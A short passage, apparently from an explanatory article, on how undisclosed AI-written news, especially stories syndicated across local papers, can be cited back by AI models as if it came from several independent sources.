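None of these cases traces one invented sentence through the full loop. Doing so would require knowing that a model wrote the original article, and 193 of the 200 flagged articles carried no disclosure of AI use. A detector could suggest which articles to investigate, but someone would still have to show that the assistant got the claim from that particular article.

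For national news, the loop is probably a minor source of error. Assistants tend to cite large outlets, which publish fewer AI-written articles, and other reporters are usually covering the same events. The risk is greater for local news, where small papers use AI more and the *Courier* may be the only source. Some American chains also share stories among their papers, so several may publish the same article. An assistant could then find the lorry crash on four news sites and cite all four, although the story came from one model.
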